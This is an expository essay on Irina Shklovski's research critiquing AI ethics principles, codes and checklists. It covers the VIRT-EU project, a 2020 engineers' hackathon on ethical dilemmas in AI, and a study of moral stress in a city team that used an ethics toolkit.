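# Irina Shklovski's critique of principles and checklists in responsible AI

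## What principles and checklists ask of developers, and how Shklovski came to study them

Irina Shklovski is Professor of Communication and Computing at the University of Copenhagen. She studies how engineers, designers and company founders deal with ethical questions while they build technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). In work mostly done with co-authors, she argues that people who build AI systems cannot learn what to do from ethical principles, codes of conduct and checklists alone. She thinks these tools need support, above all time to discuss hard cases and a clear division of responsibility, but she does not want to abolish them.

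Shklovski's argument belongs to the field of responsible AI, the effort to keep AI systems from harming people or treating them unfairly. Much of that effort has gone into writing various kinds of documents.

### From principles to toolkits

An AI ethics principle is a short statement of a value that AI systems should respect, such as fairness or privacy. The Australian Government has a voluntary set of eight. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues gave a summary of the set to 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency before interviewing them. Five of the eight entries in the summary begin with "AI systems should", which leaves open who must act. Sanderson and colleagues observe that principles of this kind seem to be written with users and affected people in mind more than developers.

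A code of conduct commits people, either members of a profession or employees of a company, to behave in certain ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), two large professional bodies, both have one. Such a code partly settles who must act, but an engineer who has promised to avoid harm still has to work out whether a particular design choice causes any.

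An ethics checklist is a fixed list of questions or steps that a team completes to show that it has considered ethical issues. An ethics toolkit is usually bigger and includes workshop materials, cards, templates and often a checklist, all meant to turn principles into work tasks.

The later forms grew out of dissatisfaction with the earlier ones. According to *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), researchers first tried to identify the right principles and then, in a phase known as "from what to how", tried to turn them into guidance for practitioners. This second stage produced many tools. An earlier review that the paper cites found the vast majority of them severely limited in usability, and the paper finds little evidence that they changed how anyone governs AI. It proposes a third stage, in which tools are fitted to the context where people use them.

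Criticism of the toolkits goes beyond usability. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined how they portray the work of ethics and who does it. It found that they mostly frame ethics as technical work for individual technical practitioners, even when the same toolkits call for wider participation. They also leave out the organisational and political side of the job. A developer might learn from such a toolkit how to spot a problem but get no help in dealing with a manager who doesn't want to hear about it.

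### Eighty-four documents and one principle

Early guidelines for ethical AI agreed fairly well on values. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and justice or fairness in 68, although no principle appeared in all of them. These counts are more than seven years old, but they describe the field as it was when Shklovski and her colleagues began asking engineers about it.

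Only three of the 84 documents in the same review were written specifically for developers or designers outside the issuing organisation, a finding that bears directly on her critique. Many of the others presumably had developers among their readers, since 27 addressed several groups and 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff. Two years later, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) made a similar complaint in *Operationalising AI ethics*, writing that AI ethics remained highly abstract and of limited use to those who design the systems.

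Transparency, the most popular principle, is a good test case. Under the Australian version, people should know when an AI system significantly affects them and be able to find out when they are dealing with one. Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants and turns the principle into a checklist item: "Have we documented how the system ranks applicants, and have we disclosed it?" What has the team done when it ticks yes?

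Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines calling for disclosure varied greatly on what developers should disclose. Some called for the source code, others for the use of data, the system's limitations, the evidence for using AI in the first place, or the investments behind it. A team can therefore tick the disclosure box by publishing either one paragraph about its data or all its code.

Documentation also has to serve different readers. A rejected applicant wants a reason, an auditor wants records, and an engineer who inherits the software wants to know how the parts fit together. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*, a report by Shklovski's team with the Association of Nordic Engineers and the think tank DataEthics.eu, grew out of a 2020 hackathon with working engineers. It notes that engineers usually write technical documentation in a terse, formal style for other technical people. Such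 documents do little to answer questions about fairness. The report recommends recording the decisions behind a system as well as its architecture, but acknowledges that this takes time from already tight schedules. Commercial secrecy also limits what a company will release.

It is also unclear when the documentation should be done. Documentation completed before launch can become outdated if the company retrains the system a month later. And if the rankings turn out to disadvantage older applicants, a ticked box doesn't establish whether the responsibility lies with the engineer who filled in the form, the manager who set the deadline, or the employer who bought the software. The report found no clear ways to define any of this.

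The item would be better if it named the document, the reader, the date and the responsible person. But somebody would first have to choose these for this particular system, and the principle of transparency does not determine them. Transparency may also conflict with other principles. One of Sanderson and colleagues' interviewees noted that finding out who is accountable for a failure can require information that the parties want to keep private.

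### VIRT-EU and the developers of connected devices

Shklovski worked on this problem in another industry before the AI hackathon. She coordinated VIRT-EU, a three-year European Union research project on the Internet of Things (IoT) that began in January 2017. The IoT includes watches, toys, household sensors and other objects that collect data and send it over a network. The IT University of Copenhagen led the consortium. Its partners were the London School of Economics, Uppsala University, the Polytechnic University of Turin, the Copenhagen Institute of Interaction Design and the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

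According to LSE's *Virt-EU* page, the project set out to understand how IoT innovators "enact ethics" as they design devices, to build a new framework for assessing privacy, ethical and social impact, and to develop tools for reflection during design. The researchers wanted to see what developers did about values in their ordinary work, whether or not anyone called it ethics. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary on the European Commission's research website, lists the methods as qualitative inquiry, data mining, analysis of social networks and design research with developers.

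The fullest account of this kind of fieldwork is a related paper, *Addressing ethical gaps in ‘Technology for Good’* (2022), by Alison Powell, Funda Ustek-Spilda, Sebastián Lehuedé and Shklovski. Between 2017 and 2020, the researchers interviewed people and attended events in London, Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Copenhagen and Belgrade, logging over 100 instances of fieldwork. They chose start-ups because small, young companies might have more room than established ones to act on ethical ideas. They did not require participants to have expressed an interest in ethics.

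The researchers found that good intentions were common but the capacity to act on them was missing. A user interface designer said colleagues who wanted ethical interfaces got "interrupted" by brand and marketing managers, who wanted more customer data and more time spent in the app. At an accelerator, a programme that trains and funds start-ups, a presenter went through a list of admirable principles and added, "If your company doesn't have principles, you can fake the ones here". The accelerator taught founders how to pitch to investors but gave them little substantive help with ethical risks. Some founders drew no pay for two years, and people around them celebrated this as dedication.

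Powell and colleagues draw three criticisms from such cases. People in the sector treat virtue as a property of individuals. They also assume that those individuals are free to act, when investors, managers and social position all constrain them. And they expect good intentions to produce good outcomes. To illustrate the last point, the paper describes a participant who wanted to build ethics into software early so that nobody would need to think about it again. If the code used too much energy, the system would automatically arrange to plant trees.

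The authors include themselves in the criticism. They had started from virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what makes a good person, and had often opened conversations by asking participants whether they had encountered any ethical issues. They came to think that this had pushed people to present ethics as a matter of single, urgent choices. So they added two other traditions. Care ethics starts from people's dependence on one another and draws attention to the work of maintaining things over time. The capability approach looks at what people are able to do within their constraints. On this view, one has to look at what a founder could do differently given what investors expect, as well as whether the founder complies with data protection law.

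This evidence is ethnographic and comes from start-up networks in a handful of European cities. It can show in some detail how a constraint operates, but not how many developers work under it.

### Tools for starting a conversation

VIRT-EU also had to deliver something practical, and in December 2019 it launched a "service package" on a public website. According to *VIRT-EU Service Package* (Ruiz Diaz, 2019), the package includes the Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA), a questionnaire about the effects of a product and the data it collects. It also includes the Ethical Stack, a set of online exercises in which a team maps its product and compares what it is trying to make with what it is actually making. Four paper tools serve a similar purpose offline. The rest of the package consists of workshop scripts and an ethics primer based on virtue ethics, care ethics and the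 capability approach.

In its launch statement, VIRT-EU (2019) offered these tools "rather than providing yet-another-checklist". They were meant to give developers the language, structure and authority to discuss ethics. Authority is an unusual thing to want from a toolkit, but it makes sense given the fieldwork, in which the designer who lost to the marketing department was aware of the ethical issue but lacked the authority to prevail.

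The contrast with checklists is less sharp than the slogan, though. PESIA is a list of questions, and a hurried team could presumably fill it in as mechanically as any other form. What distinguishes it is the intended use, and there the evidence is thin. Ruiz Diaz modestly calls the tools prototypes and says that a comparatively small project could not bring about immediate global change. A later article on the Commission's website, CORDIS's *The ethics of designing smart devices*, declares the toolkit "the new standard" for engaging developers about ethics, but gives no figures on who uses it or on any product that changed as a result. More useful is what Shklovski says there about the developers themselves. She declines to blame them for the failings of data-intensive technology, because she and her colleagues had found them anxious and uncertain about their own decisions. (Her later research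 on moral stress takes up that anxiety.)

### The translation, implementation and accountability gaps

When Shklovski's team turned to AI, it identified three gaps between principles and practice, which are different from the "ethical gaps" in the start-up paper. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* defines the three, and *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), an independent study of developers in industry, contains an example of each, though it doesn't use the terms.

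The translation gap is the difficulty of recognising that a technical choice is, or may become, an ethical issue. The developers in the 2019 study considered only physical harm relevant to their responsibility and felt that none of their systems could cause it. They could have agreed with a principle of avoiding harm and still seen nothing in their own work to which it applied.

The implementation gap occurs when someone recognizes an issue but has no good way to act on it in code or in working practice. Developers in the same study accepted transparency as a goal, yet did not formally pursue it. They could speculate about the social effects of their systems but had no means of addressing them.

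The accountability gap is the lack of clarity about who answers to whom for what a system does. The developers felt accountable for handling errors in their programs and had the means to do so; one said, "I aim to make error free software". There was little discussion of wider responsibility, which leaves it unclear who is responsible when a system runs without errors but still harms people.

A well-chosen checklist question can narrow the translation gap by making a developer notice something. It can help somewhat with implementation if it comes with a method. It can do much less about accountability, because a team cannot allocate responsibility among managers, clients and regulators by filling in its own form.

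The same three terms organise a more recent project at Linköping University in Sweden, where Shklovski is a visiting professor. The university's *Operationalising ethics for AI* lists her and Katherine Harrison as contacts for the project's workshops on synthetic data, artificially generated data that stands in for real records, but does not present her as the project's leader. One of the two case studies concerns synthetic data and the other explainability, meaning how far people can understand why a system produced a given result. Her recent publications, several of them with Harrison, cover both subjects.

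The hackathon report described the implementation gap as a lack of practical guidance. The Linköping description is slightly different, citing "a proliferation of tools but few clear routes to action". If that is right, the gap persisted after toolkits became available, and producing more of them is unlikely to close it.

### Why ethics is not a "problem to be fixed"

Shklovski presented her position to computer scientists in a 2023 talk at the University of Copenhagen. In DIKU's abstract for the talk, *What's the deal with ethics in computing (and AI)?*, she notes the general agreement that ethical concerns matter in technical work and asks what this means for computer science. She says she will show when a technical difficulty can become an ethical one, and why computer scientists cannot treat ethics as a "problem to be fixed".

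The two halves of that plan belong together. If a technical choice can become an ethical concern when the system gains new users or its owner finds a new purpose for it, one check cannot cover it permanently. The automatic tree planting was an attempt to handle an ethical concern like an ordinary fault, which an engineer can normally fix once and consider resolved.

Shklovski does not say that checks are useless. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* calls the emerging standards and guidelines "essential" but objects to relying on them without processes that ensure their implementation. It recommends more documentation and testing, along with certification. Shklovski's 2025–2026 fellowship project, described in NetIAS's *Irina Shklovski*, deals more directly with how rules are made. It studies the European Union's AI Act and examines, among other things, how values and fundamental rights change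 as they are written into technical standards.

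## The 2020 engineers' hackathon and the argument for room to doubt

On 3 and 4 September 2020, engineers from the Nordic countries and elsewhere met online to discuss why published principles of AI ethics helped them so little at work. The Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE), which brings together engineers' unions, organised the event with the IEEE, DataEthics.eu and Shklovski's team at the University of Copenhagen. They called it a hackathon, although the participants talked rather than programmed.

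The event's report, *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*, does not give the number of participants. In its announcement, *Hackathon "Ethical dilemmas in AI"*, IEEE Region 8 planned for about 50 experts, 25 from the IEEE and 25 from ANE. In a separate call for participants, it invited academics and students as well as working engineers, and encouraged but did not require them to attend both days. The sessions ran from nine to noon each day, six hours in all.

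### Two mornings of discussion

Before the event, the Copenhagen researchers wrote a framing paper that reviewed existing guidelines and asked participants to think about the gaps between principles and practice. They also prepared an anonymous online questionnaire. Most respondents knew of several sets of guidelines, standards or principles, but the answers showed that engineers were not actively using many of them. The report gives neither percentages nor the number of replies, so we can infer little about the profession as a whole. The answers do count against the simplest explanation, that engineers ignore the guidelines because they have never heard of them.

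Participants split into four groups, each with a real case: a companion robot, software that tracks employees' productivity, a project that collects health data to predict healthy ageing, and algorithms that predict students' grades. The organisers used cases so that people could bring up their own experience but did not have to. Each group defined the problem from an engineer's point of view and listed the responsibilities that engineers should take on. Then, in an exercise from the VIRT-EU toolkit, they considered what would happen if everyone in the world used the product, and what its developers might have overlooked. Finally, everyone met to agree on a common set of proposals.

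The organisers recorded and transcribed the discussions and deleted the video. The researchers analysed anonymised transcripts, then traced the passages they wanted to quote back to the speakers. These speakers had all asked to be named, and they approved their quotations before publication. That was considerate, but engineers speaking under their own names are probably less frank about their employers.

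The sample is a reason for more caution. The report describes the participants as self-selected and "already deeply interested in ethics in AI". Some worked on policy or standards, and several had contributed to the IEEE's own guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*. This selection arguably strengthens the questionnaire finding, because if people who volunteer for an ethics event don't use the guidelines, their less interested colleagues probably don't either. But it weakens the support for the recommendations, which called for more standards, more certification and a larger role for trade unions. The event's organisers included a body that writes standards and an association of unions. At least eight of the report's quotations come from one participant, Randy Soper, although three of these summarise a group's discussion.

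The call for places to discuss ethics also predated the 2020 hackathon. The Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE) held a hackathon with the IT University of Copenhagen in September 2018, which Shklovski helped to develop, according to the university's *Results from AI & Ethics Hackathon* (2018). In its recommendations from that event, ANE asked for spaces for "a living dialogue" about AI and for a way to appeal against harmful decisions. The 2020 organisers started from this earlier work, so the two events are not independent evidence.

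*AI Ethics* (2022), a broader survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries, found that respondents most often reported a lack of ethical knowledge, legal frameworks and monitoring bodies as challenges. The engineers at the hackathon had described much the same situation.

### What the engineers said

The participants agreed that transparency was important and that they would achieve it mainly through documentation. They found explainability harder. Soper called explanation "an obligation, a challenge, and a design choice". Engineers owe people an explanation, cannot explain everything, and have to design systems to be explainable from the start. Erik Mowinckel described a trade-off between a system that people can explain completely, which would rule out machine learning, and one that reaches its goal without anyone knowing how. Mikael Anneroth of Ericsson Research thought that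 a person affected by a decision had little use for the source code and would rather know "why did I get this specific response".

Where a full explanation was impossible, many participants wanted a human expert to make the final decision. Mowinckel argued that experts and algorithms should do better together, because machine learning catches most real cases but raises false alarms, while experts raise few false alarms but miss cases. Somebody would also be responsible for the result. However, an expert who reviews only what the software flags can remove false alarms but cannot find the cases it missed. The engineers acknowledged that human reviewers are biased too, and the report adds that no company can have an expert check every decision of a system whose main advantage is speed.

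The engineers accepted some responsibility but resisted taking all of it. Many did not feel equipped to recognise an ethical issue, or powerful enough to act on one inside a company. *Listen to the Engineers* (2021), the Association of Nordic Engineers' statement that accompanied the report, says that engineers are ready to take responsibility but cannot take it alone. This position is convenient for an engineers' association, but it is also plausible, since managers decide what to build and customers decide how to use it. One participant, Javier Poveda Figueroa, placed responsibility both on the managers who choose to use an algorithm and on engineers, who should have the right skills before they accept such a job.

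Participants got little help from the ACM and IEEE professional codes, which they knew but considered too vague to apply to the particular technologies they were building. Some outside evidence supports this complaint. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes an earlier study that found no evidence that the ACM code affected ethical decisions. The code's vagueness may explain that result, but so may a lack of time or authority, which a more precise code would not fix.

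Most of the discussions eventually turned to governance, meaning the arrangements that determine who makes decisions and who is responsible for what. Participants were most unsure about whom to approach when an ethical issue came up. Some looked to their employers and others to trade unions. Many also thought commercial concerns would usually outweigh ethical ones unless governments applied pressure.

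### Documentation and the robot in the nursery

The researchers drew the idea of "nodes of certainty" from these discussions. This is their term for familiar engineering practices adapted to give engineers something firm to rely on when handling ethical issues. The engineers supplied the practices themselves. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* lists six such nodes, beginning with documentation, and describes limits to all of them.

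The report's example for documentation is a robot that suits elderly care but may not suit childcare. It gives no further details, but an imagined case shows how documentation would help. A care home wants a robot that keeps residents company and alerts staff when someone falls. The engineers tune the fall detector to adult bodies and assume that the person in the room can tell the robot to stop. Ordinary technical documentation would describe the sensors, the software and the detector's error rate. A nursery later considering the robot could read this and conclude that the detector works, unaware that the engineers had only adults in mind.

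The engineers at the hackathon wanted records to include the reasons for their choices and the context in which they expected people to use a system. With such a record, the nursery could see which assumptions fail for a two-year-old. Participants also suggested that a team write down a project's purpose as a collective agreement. An engineer who objects to selling the robot to nurseries could then appeal to that agreement rather than only to their own conscience.

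None of this stops the sale unless the nursery reads the record, someone who isn't an engineer can understand it, and somebody at the robot company has the authority to refuse the order. Some of what the robot has learned from data may also be hard to describe. Engineers might save time by automating the paperwork, but the report describes this as a problematic direction if ethical reviews come to depend on the records. Software can easily log which version of the detector the company shipped, but it is much less clear that it can log why the team thought the detector was good enough.

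### The other five nodes

Testing has the same difficulty with unexpected uses. Participants wanted realistic, public tests before release, but no set of tests can cover every situation in which people will use a system. Ali Hessami, a guest speaker who worked on the IEEE's ethics certification programme, argued that periodic testing could not give enough assurance for systems that adapt, and called for real-time monitoring. Many AI models change only when a company updates them, but his argument still largely applies because the people and places around them change anyway.

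The engineers expected standards to exist, especially where mistakes could do serious damage. Standards would let them follow an agreed procedure instead of each team inventing its own. But in 2020 standards bodies were still writing the standards for trustworthy AI, and it was not yet clear how useful those standards would be.

Certification could apply to a person's skills, to a product or to a whole company. Engineers who felt unsure of their competence liked the idea of certifying skills, since a certificate would reassure them and their colleagues. They argued sharply over labelling companies "ethically aligned", because a company can change its practices after earning the label.

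Oversight is meant to ensure that companies follow the standards, but government inspectors may lack the technical knowledge to keep up with the field. Automated oversight is cheaper, but it is poor at noticing unexpected problems, and somebody has to oversee it too. Many participants favoured human reviewers, but experts are expensive. Companies often use poorly protected gig workers for this kind of job, which raises questions about the workers' pay and expertise.

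The last node is punishment. Participants thought companies might need the threat of punishment before they would spend money on ethics, and that even individuals should face consequences for clearly unethical conduct. But they could not settle which decisions count as unethical or when to punish them. Fear of punishment also works against the no-blame culture they wanted, in which people can admit mistakes so that others learn from them.

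Ansgar Koene, one of the participants, compared aviation with health care. After an aviation accident, people who cooperate with the investigation are in principle free from liability unless there is evidence of criminal neglect. In health care, people keep quiet because they expect lawsuits. The report proposes a similar arrangement for engineers, who should escape punishment if they did not intend harm and took an active part in discussions about ethics. The second condition is risky because some people will attend for the protection, making the discussion another box to tick. The arrangement also does not settle what a company owes to someone its product has harmed.

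### Places to learn, argue and object

Nodes of certainty help with an ethical issue after someone has noticed it. The report recommends three kinds of space to help people notice issues and challenge the usual ways of handling them. "Space" here includes time and protection as well as places.

The first is education, both at university and during a career. Jordi Domingo-Pascual, who teaches engineering in Barcelona, said engineers get no education in the humanities and social sciences. He expected them to learn enough to question themselves and their colleagues, not to become experts.

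Spaces for discussion would exist inside companies, at events run by outside organisations such as unions, and between engineers and politicians. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) describes an example inside a company, a series of workshops at Google. Teams compare their current plans with the values they have stated and look for conflicts that require a trade-off, while facilitators avoid lecturing on moral principles. A later paper, *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), draws on 70 such workshops to describe failures and propose design principles. Whether a team can change its plans after a workshop still depends on its managers.

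Finally, engineers need somewhere to take concerns they cannot safely raise at work. Non-disclosure agreements and commercial secrecy limit what they can tell outsiders, and they may lose their jobs if they complain to a manager. All four groups asked for whistleblower protection. Some participants suggested an ethics officer within the company, but the report argues that an independent outside body would be better, because an officer employed by the company is subject to the same hierarchy.

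The European Union adopted a directive to protect whistleblowers in October 2019, and member states had until December 2021 to write it into national law. The Danish engineers' union also offered legal advice and compensation to members who lost their jobs after blowing the whistle. But the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so the independent body would still have a good deal to do for engineers worried about something legal.

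The participants said they all wanted these spaces but individually felt they had no time for them. The report concludes that the push for them has to come partly from outside the workplace, which is one reason it gives unions such a large role.

### From certainty to doubt

In January 2022, Shklovski and Carolina Némethy, an anthropologist who had worked on the hackathon, published a research article based on it. The Association of Nordic Engineers lists it as *Nodes of certainty and spaces for doubt in AI ethics for engineers*. The article makes a philosophical argument from the tension between the report's two main ideas.

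When the engineers were uncertain about ethical issues, they looked for clear responsibilities and ways to hold people to them. Shklovski and Némethy take this desire seriously. A standard to follow and a form of documentation to complete let an engineer act when a principle alone might leave them stuck. But technology and society change together, so a standard that was adequate when experts wrote it can later become inadequate. If nobody can question it, engineers will keep complying with it and believe they have dealt with the ethics. Someone must therefore be able to doubt the standards, guidelines and checklists, and so hold them to account. Shklovski and Némethy go further and equate this capacity to doubt accepted certainties with the process of ethics itself.

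The care robot shows why the argument has some force. If its excellent documentation clearly states that it is for elderly care, the nursery will know not to use it. But the care home may conclude from the same sentence that the robot is good for old people. A resident with dementia may not understand that it reports on her, and the home may cut its night staff because it has the robot. The record contains no error, and the team has followed its procedure. People will notice the problem only if someone can still question the conclusion that the robot is suitable for elderly care.

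Shklovski and Némethy describe this task as permanent, using a term from Mikhail Bakhtin, the Russian philosopher and literary theorist. His word *nezavershennost* is usually translated as "unfinalizability", but they suggest that "unfinishness" may suit their purpose better because it implies that the work of ethics is never done. Bakhtin developed the idea partly by comparing fictional characters, whom an author can complete, with living people, who can always do something that upsets the final description. The article also cites his early work on answerability. *Dialog-IA*, a discussion of AI based on Bakhtin's theory of dialogue, connects that work with responsibility for one's actions and their products. Together, the two ideas suggest that a team remains responsible for a product after finishing it.

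The hackathon is good evidence that this group of engineers wanted both certainty and places to talk. The claim that ethics consists in doubting certainties is the researchers' own, and six hours of discussion could hardly establish a philosophical claim like that. The engineers may also have wanted to talk for a different reason. The report describes discussion as a way to "perhaps in time agree" on how to identify ethical issues and what to do about them. On that view, discussion is useful because it eventually reduces doubt, whereas Shklovski and Némethy want to preserve some doubt.

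Later research suggests that Shklovski and Némethy are at least right about how common uncertainty is. For *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 23 AI practitioners and drew on observation of another in an industry laboratory. The practitioners faced constant ambiguity and dealt with it through rules of thumb, intuition and improvisation. Bennett proposes that such moments can be productive for ethical reflection, which is close to Shklovski and Némethy's view, but doesn't show that teams who reflect in this way build better systems.

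### How much doubt is enough?

A company also has to release its product at some point. Shklovski and Némethy ask for "just enough" room for "reasonable doubt", so they do not want endless deliberation. But a team can't tell from either phrase when to stop. Reasonable doubt is workable in a criminal trial because the law specifies who must be convinced, which side carries the burden of proof and what happens if the doubt remains. An engineering team has no such rules unless somebody creates them.

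Doubt can also serve people who want to do less. A manager with a deadline may doubt that another month of testing is necessary, and may present this as open-minded questioning of an outdated standard. If ethics is the process of doubting accepted certainties, it is hard to say why the engineer's doubt is right and the manager's is wrong. Telling them apart requires some further idea of which doubts to take seriously, for example those about harm to people who have no say in the decision. Some certainties should also be very hard to question, and an engineer who is sure that she must not falsify test results is not failing at ethics.

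*Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* offers part of an answer by calling for a governance framework that sets out whom engineers can turn to when in doubt, and for bodies that can hear appeals. It does not state who may delay a launch or what evidence would justify doing so. Still, the two halves of the proposal could work together. A standard would set out when the team may release the care robot, and a named person would make the decision. Engineers, care workers and residents' families could then use the spaces for doubt to reopen that decision when, say, the home cuts its night staff. This would allow individual decisions to be made while keeping ethics unfinished in Bakhtin's sense.

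This arrangement works only if reopening a decision can change it. Even then, doubting is hard on practitioners. In *You are doing it wrong*, a doctoral thesis Shklovski co-supervised, Rattay (2024) argues that ethical interventions must account for their emotional effects on practitioners. Those effects are presumably worst for an engineer whose employer invites her to raise concerns but gives her no power to act on them.

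## A European city's ethics toolkit and the moral stress that followed

The engineers at the 2020 hackathon wanted time to discuss ethics and a procedure for applying general values in their work. By 2023, one large European city had given its technical staff much of this. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025), which Shklovski co-authored, follows a team there that took the effort seriously. The team kept using the city's ethics toolkit and pushed for changes to its projects, but its members also became anxious about their work, often over matters they had no power to decide.

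The city is anonymous in the paper. About five years before the study, it worked with residents, businesses and public bodies to write a manifesto on the responsible use of data. It then brought in ethics experts and designers, who built a toolkit to fit how the city's technical teams worked. Teams had been using the workshop materials for about a year when Sonja Rattay, the first author, arrived in autumn 2023.

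Rattay, who had worked as a designer, spent five weeks in person with two teams in the innovation department and joined meetings online for about three months around that stay. She helped develop a route planner for people with mobility impairments. The study draws on 13 formal interviews, 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions. The paper focuses on the team that kept using the toolkit. It had five core members: a team lead, an AI specialist, a data scientist, a junior data analyst and a project manager.

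### A workshop in four steps

An ethics expert employed by the city leads a team's first workshop. The expert often has to start with the basics, because some participants have never noticed an ethical issue in their work. The team then works through its own project on a poster the size of a tablecloth.

Members begin by agreeing on what the project is for and whom it serves, and the answers often surprise even people who have worked together for years. Next they answer questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project. Then they score themselves on each value and list the risks that come with low scores. Finally they think of ways to reduce those risks, rank them, and write a brief that they can cut off the poster and hang by their desks.

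The middle steps resemble an ethics checklist, but the team sets its own scores and no outsider checks them. Rattay and her co-authors observe, in an early draft of the study included in her 2024 thesis, that this left the team to judge by its own conscience whether its efforts were good enough.

After the training, the city expects each team to run a shorter workshop for every new project. It also recommends that one member take charge of keeping the process going. The researchers call this person the "ethics owner", a term from earlier research on technology companies.

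### The ethics owner's task list

The data scientist took the role. Her team planned its work in three-week periods and chose the tasks for each from a running list called the backlog. She explained that if an idea was not on the list, "it will not be considered to be picked up", so after each workshop she rewrote the ideas on the sticky notes as tasks.

Writing the tasks took judgment. In one workshop, the team suggested defining a second persona (an imagined user who helps designers think about real ones) with more complicated accessibility needs. When the ethics owner wrote the task, she added that a designer should take part, because the choice would shape the project and she worried that somebody would forget. She also had to decide whether researching this user's needs should be a separate task, and leaned towards combining the two because things were moving so slowly.

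Rattay and colleagues connect the ethics owner's work to Shklovski's earlier research. In their account, the workshops gave the team room for doubt, and the ethics owner turned the doubts into nodes of certainty. This partly closes the implementation gap. But someone had to decide what each idea required in practice, and this moral judgement fell largely on the ethics owner, who also had her normal job to do. She disliked the title, which she said "feels heavy" and put "just too much on my shoulder".

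### Moral stress and moral distress

The authors call this kind of strain moral stress, a term from management research. *Moral Stress* (Reynolds, Owens and Rubenstein, 2012) defined it as a psychological state that comes from being unsure whether one can meet one's moral obligations. People who have it feel anxiety and unrest.

Nursing has an older, similar term, moral distress, which the philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced in 1984 for cases in which a nurse knows the right thing to do but the institution makes it nearly impossible. In *Moral Distress in Bioethics and Business Ethics*, Michaelson, Jameton and Liaschenko (2026) distinguish it from moral uncertainty, in which a person does not know which values apply or even what the problem is.

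Rattay and colleagues blur this distinction by treating moral distress as the nursing term for moral stress. This is understandable, since Morley, Ives and colleagues (2017), in *What is 'moral distress'?*, counted 20 definitions in the literature and proposed a broad one that covers any psychological distress directly caused by a moral event. But the difference matters because the two problems call for different help, and the city team had some of both. An ethics owner who is unsure what a task should require needs people to think it through with her, while a team that is sure a project is wrong needs the authority to stop it, and more discussion may only add to its frustration.

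Research on nurses links moral distress to avoiding certain clinical situations and eventually leaving the profession. *Exploring antecedents and consequences of managerial moral stress* (2020) found that, among managers who pay close attention to moral matters, those with more moral stress were more likely to intend to leave, even after accounting for general stress. Ethics training is meant to make people more attentive to moral matters, so it could put more of them at risk of wanting to leave.

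Colleagues on the city team eased some of the strain by reviewing one another's work, speaking up when somebody planned too optimistically, and telling the ethics owner that they valued what she did. They still suspected they were failing. In Rattay's first week, the AI specialist invited her to "tell us what we are doing wrong". The authors interpret such remarks as signs of moral stress, although some people would say the same to any visiting expert.

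Rattay also describes the second team, which the 2025 paper leaves aside. Its members were in conflict over their roles, and few cared much about the ethics work. They told her, "we are always working human-centred, so we are already ethical". Rattay thinks that people who cannot rely on their colleagues' support protect themselves by not raising difficult questions. This is plausible, but the teams also differed in training. *Moral Stress in Technical Practice* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2024), a short conference paper on the same fieldwork, reports that only part of the second team had attended the training workshop when the study began. Less training might explain some of the indifference.

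### The request for an in-house chatbot

Support from colleagues helped less when the problem came from elsewhere in the organisation. After the release of ChatGPT, other departments wanted to use AI, and upper management asked the team to develop an internal version for the city. The team kept asking whom it was for and why they were building it, first in the ethics workshop, then when they went through the backlog, and again when they planned the next three weeks. In a workshop on a similar project, the AI specialist wondered whether they were using a language model only because it was "a convenient hammer that makes every problem look like a nail".

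Management had some reason for the project, since it wanted the city to try the technology in order to make informed recommendations, and this department's job was to build prototypes for decision-makers. Some of the team's frustration may therefore have come from a vague brief, but that is also an ethical difficulty for a team that has just learned to start by asking whom a project serves.

The city had lawyers to check whether projects complied with regulations. They could not settle cases where a project met every rule "but still, your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". At one meeting Rattay recounts, the project manager argued that these questions were not the team's responsibility because the steering group had its own ethical and legal people. The team lead hesitantly agreed that a manager would have to sign off.

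Managers in a municipality can decide ordinary questions of priority, but civil servants must refer choices that belong to a political programme to the political level. The team had trouble telling which kind of choice it faced. This accountability gap existed even though the organisation had worked on its ethics for five years.

Rattay and colleagues argue that the toolkit had weakened a useful division of labour. The team's job had been to say whether something would work. Now its members also felt responsible for whether the city should want it, though they had no power to refuse. In their 2024 conference paper, they explain that acting on this responsibility is hard, because changing a project takes time and money, and persuading people higher up may take political effort. If neither is possible, the team has to compromise on its own standards and live with that.

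### The pavement-width model

The hardest case involved people outside the organisation. City planners know how wide a pavement is supposed to be, but posts, trees, roadworks, badly parked vehicles and rubbish make it narrower. The team developed a computer-vision model, software that extracts information from images, to estimate the actual width. It was meant to help people who need a certain amount of space because they use wheelchairs or other mobility aids.

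After developing the model, the team realised that it could also pick out misparked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. The city could use it to fine people more efficiently. "We were so well meaning," the AI specialist said, and afterwards wondered, "oh, should we even do this?"

An invented example shows how far the two uses differ. Suppose a bicycle takes up 60 centimetres of a two-metre-wide pavement. A wheelchair user who needs 90 centimetres can easily get through the remaining 140. The route is accessible, but a system built for enforcement would still flag the bicycle if it broke a parking rule. Now suppose the bicycle does block the way. A fine punishes its owner, but if the street has nowhere to park bicycles, another may be there tomorrow. The paper raises concerns about both punishment for objects that obstruct nobody and punishment that leaves the obstruction in place.

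A good checklist could help the team catch much of this. One item could be who else might want the system and for what. That is an obvious question, and the team could have planned for the answer if somebody had asked it before development. Other items could cover how long the city keeps the images and who may see them. The team might then decide to release only the widths and delete the labels that identify individual objects, which are decisions engineers can make and carry out.

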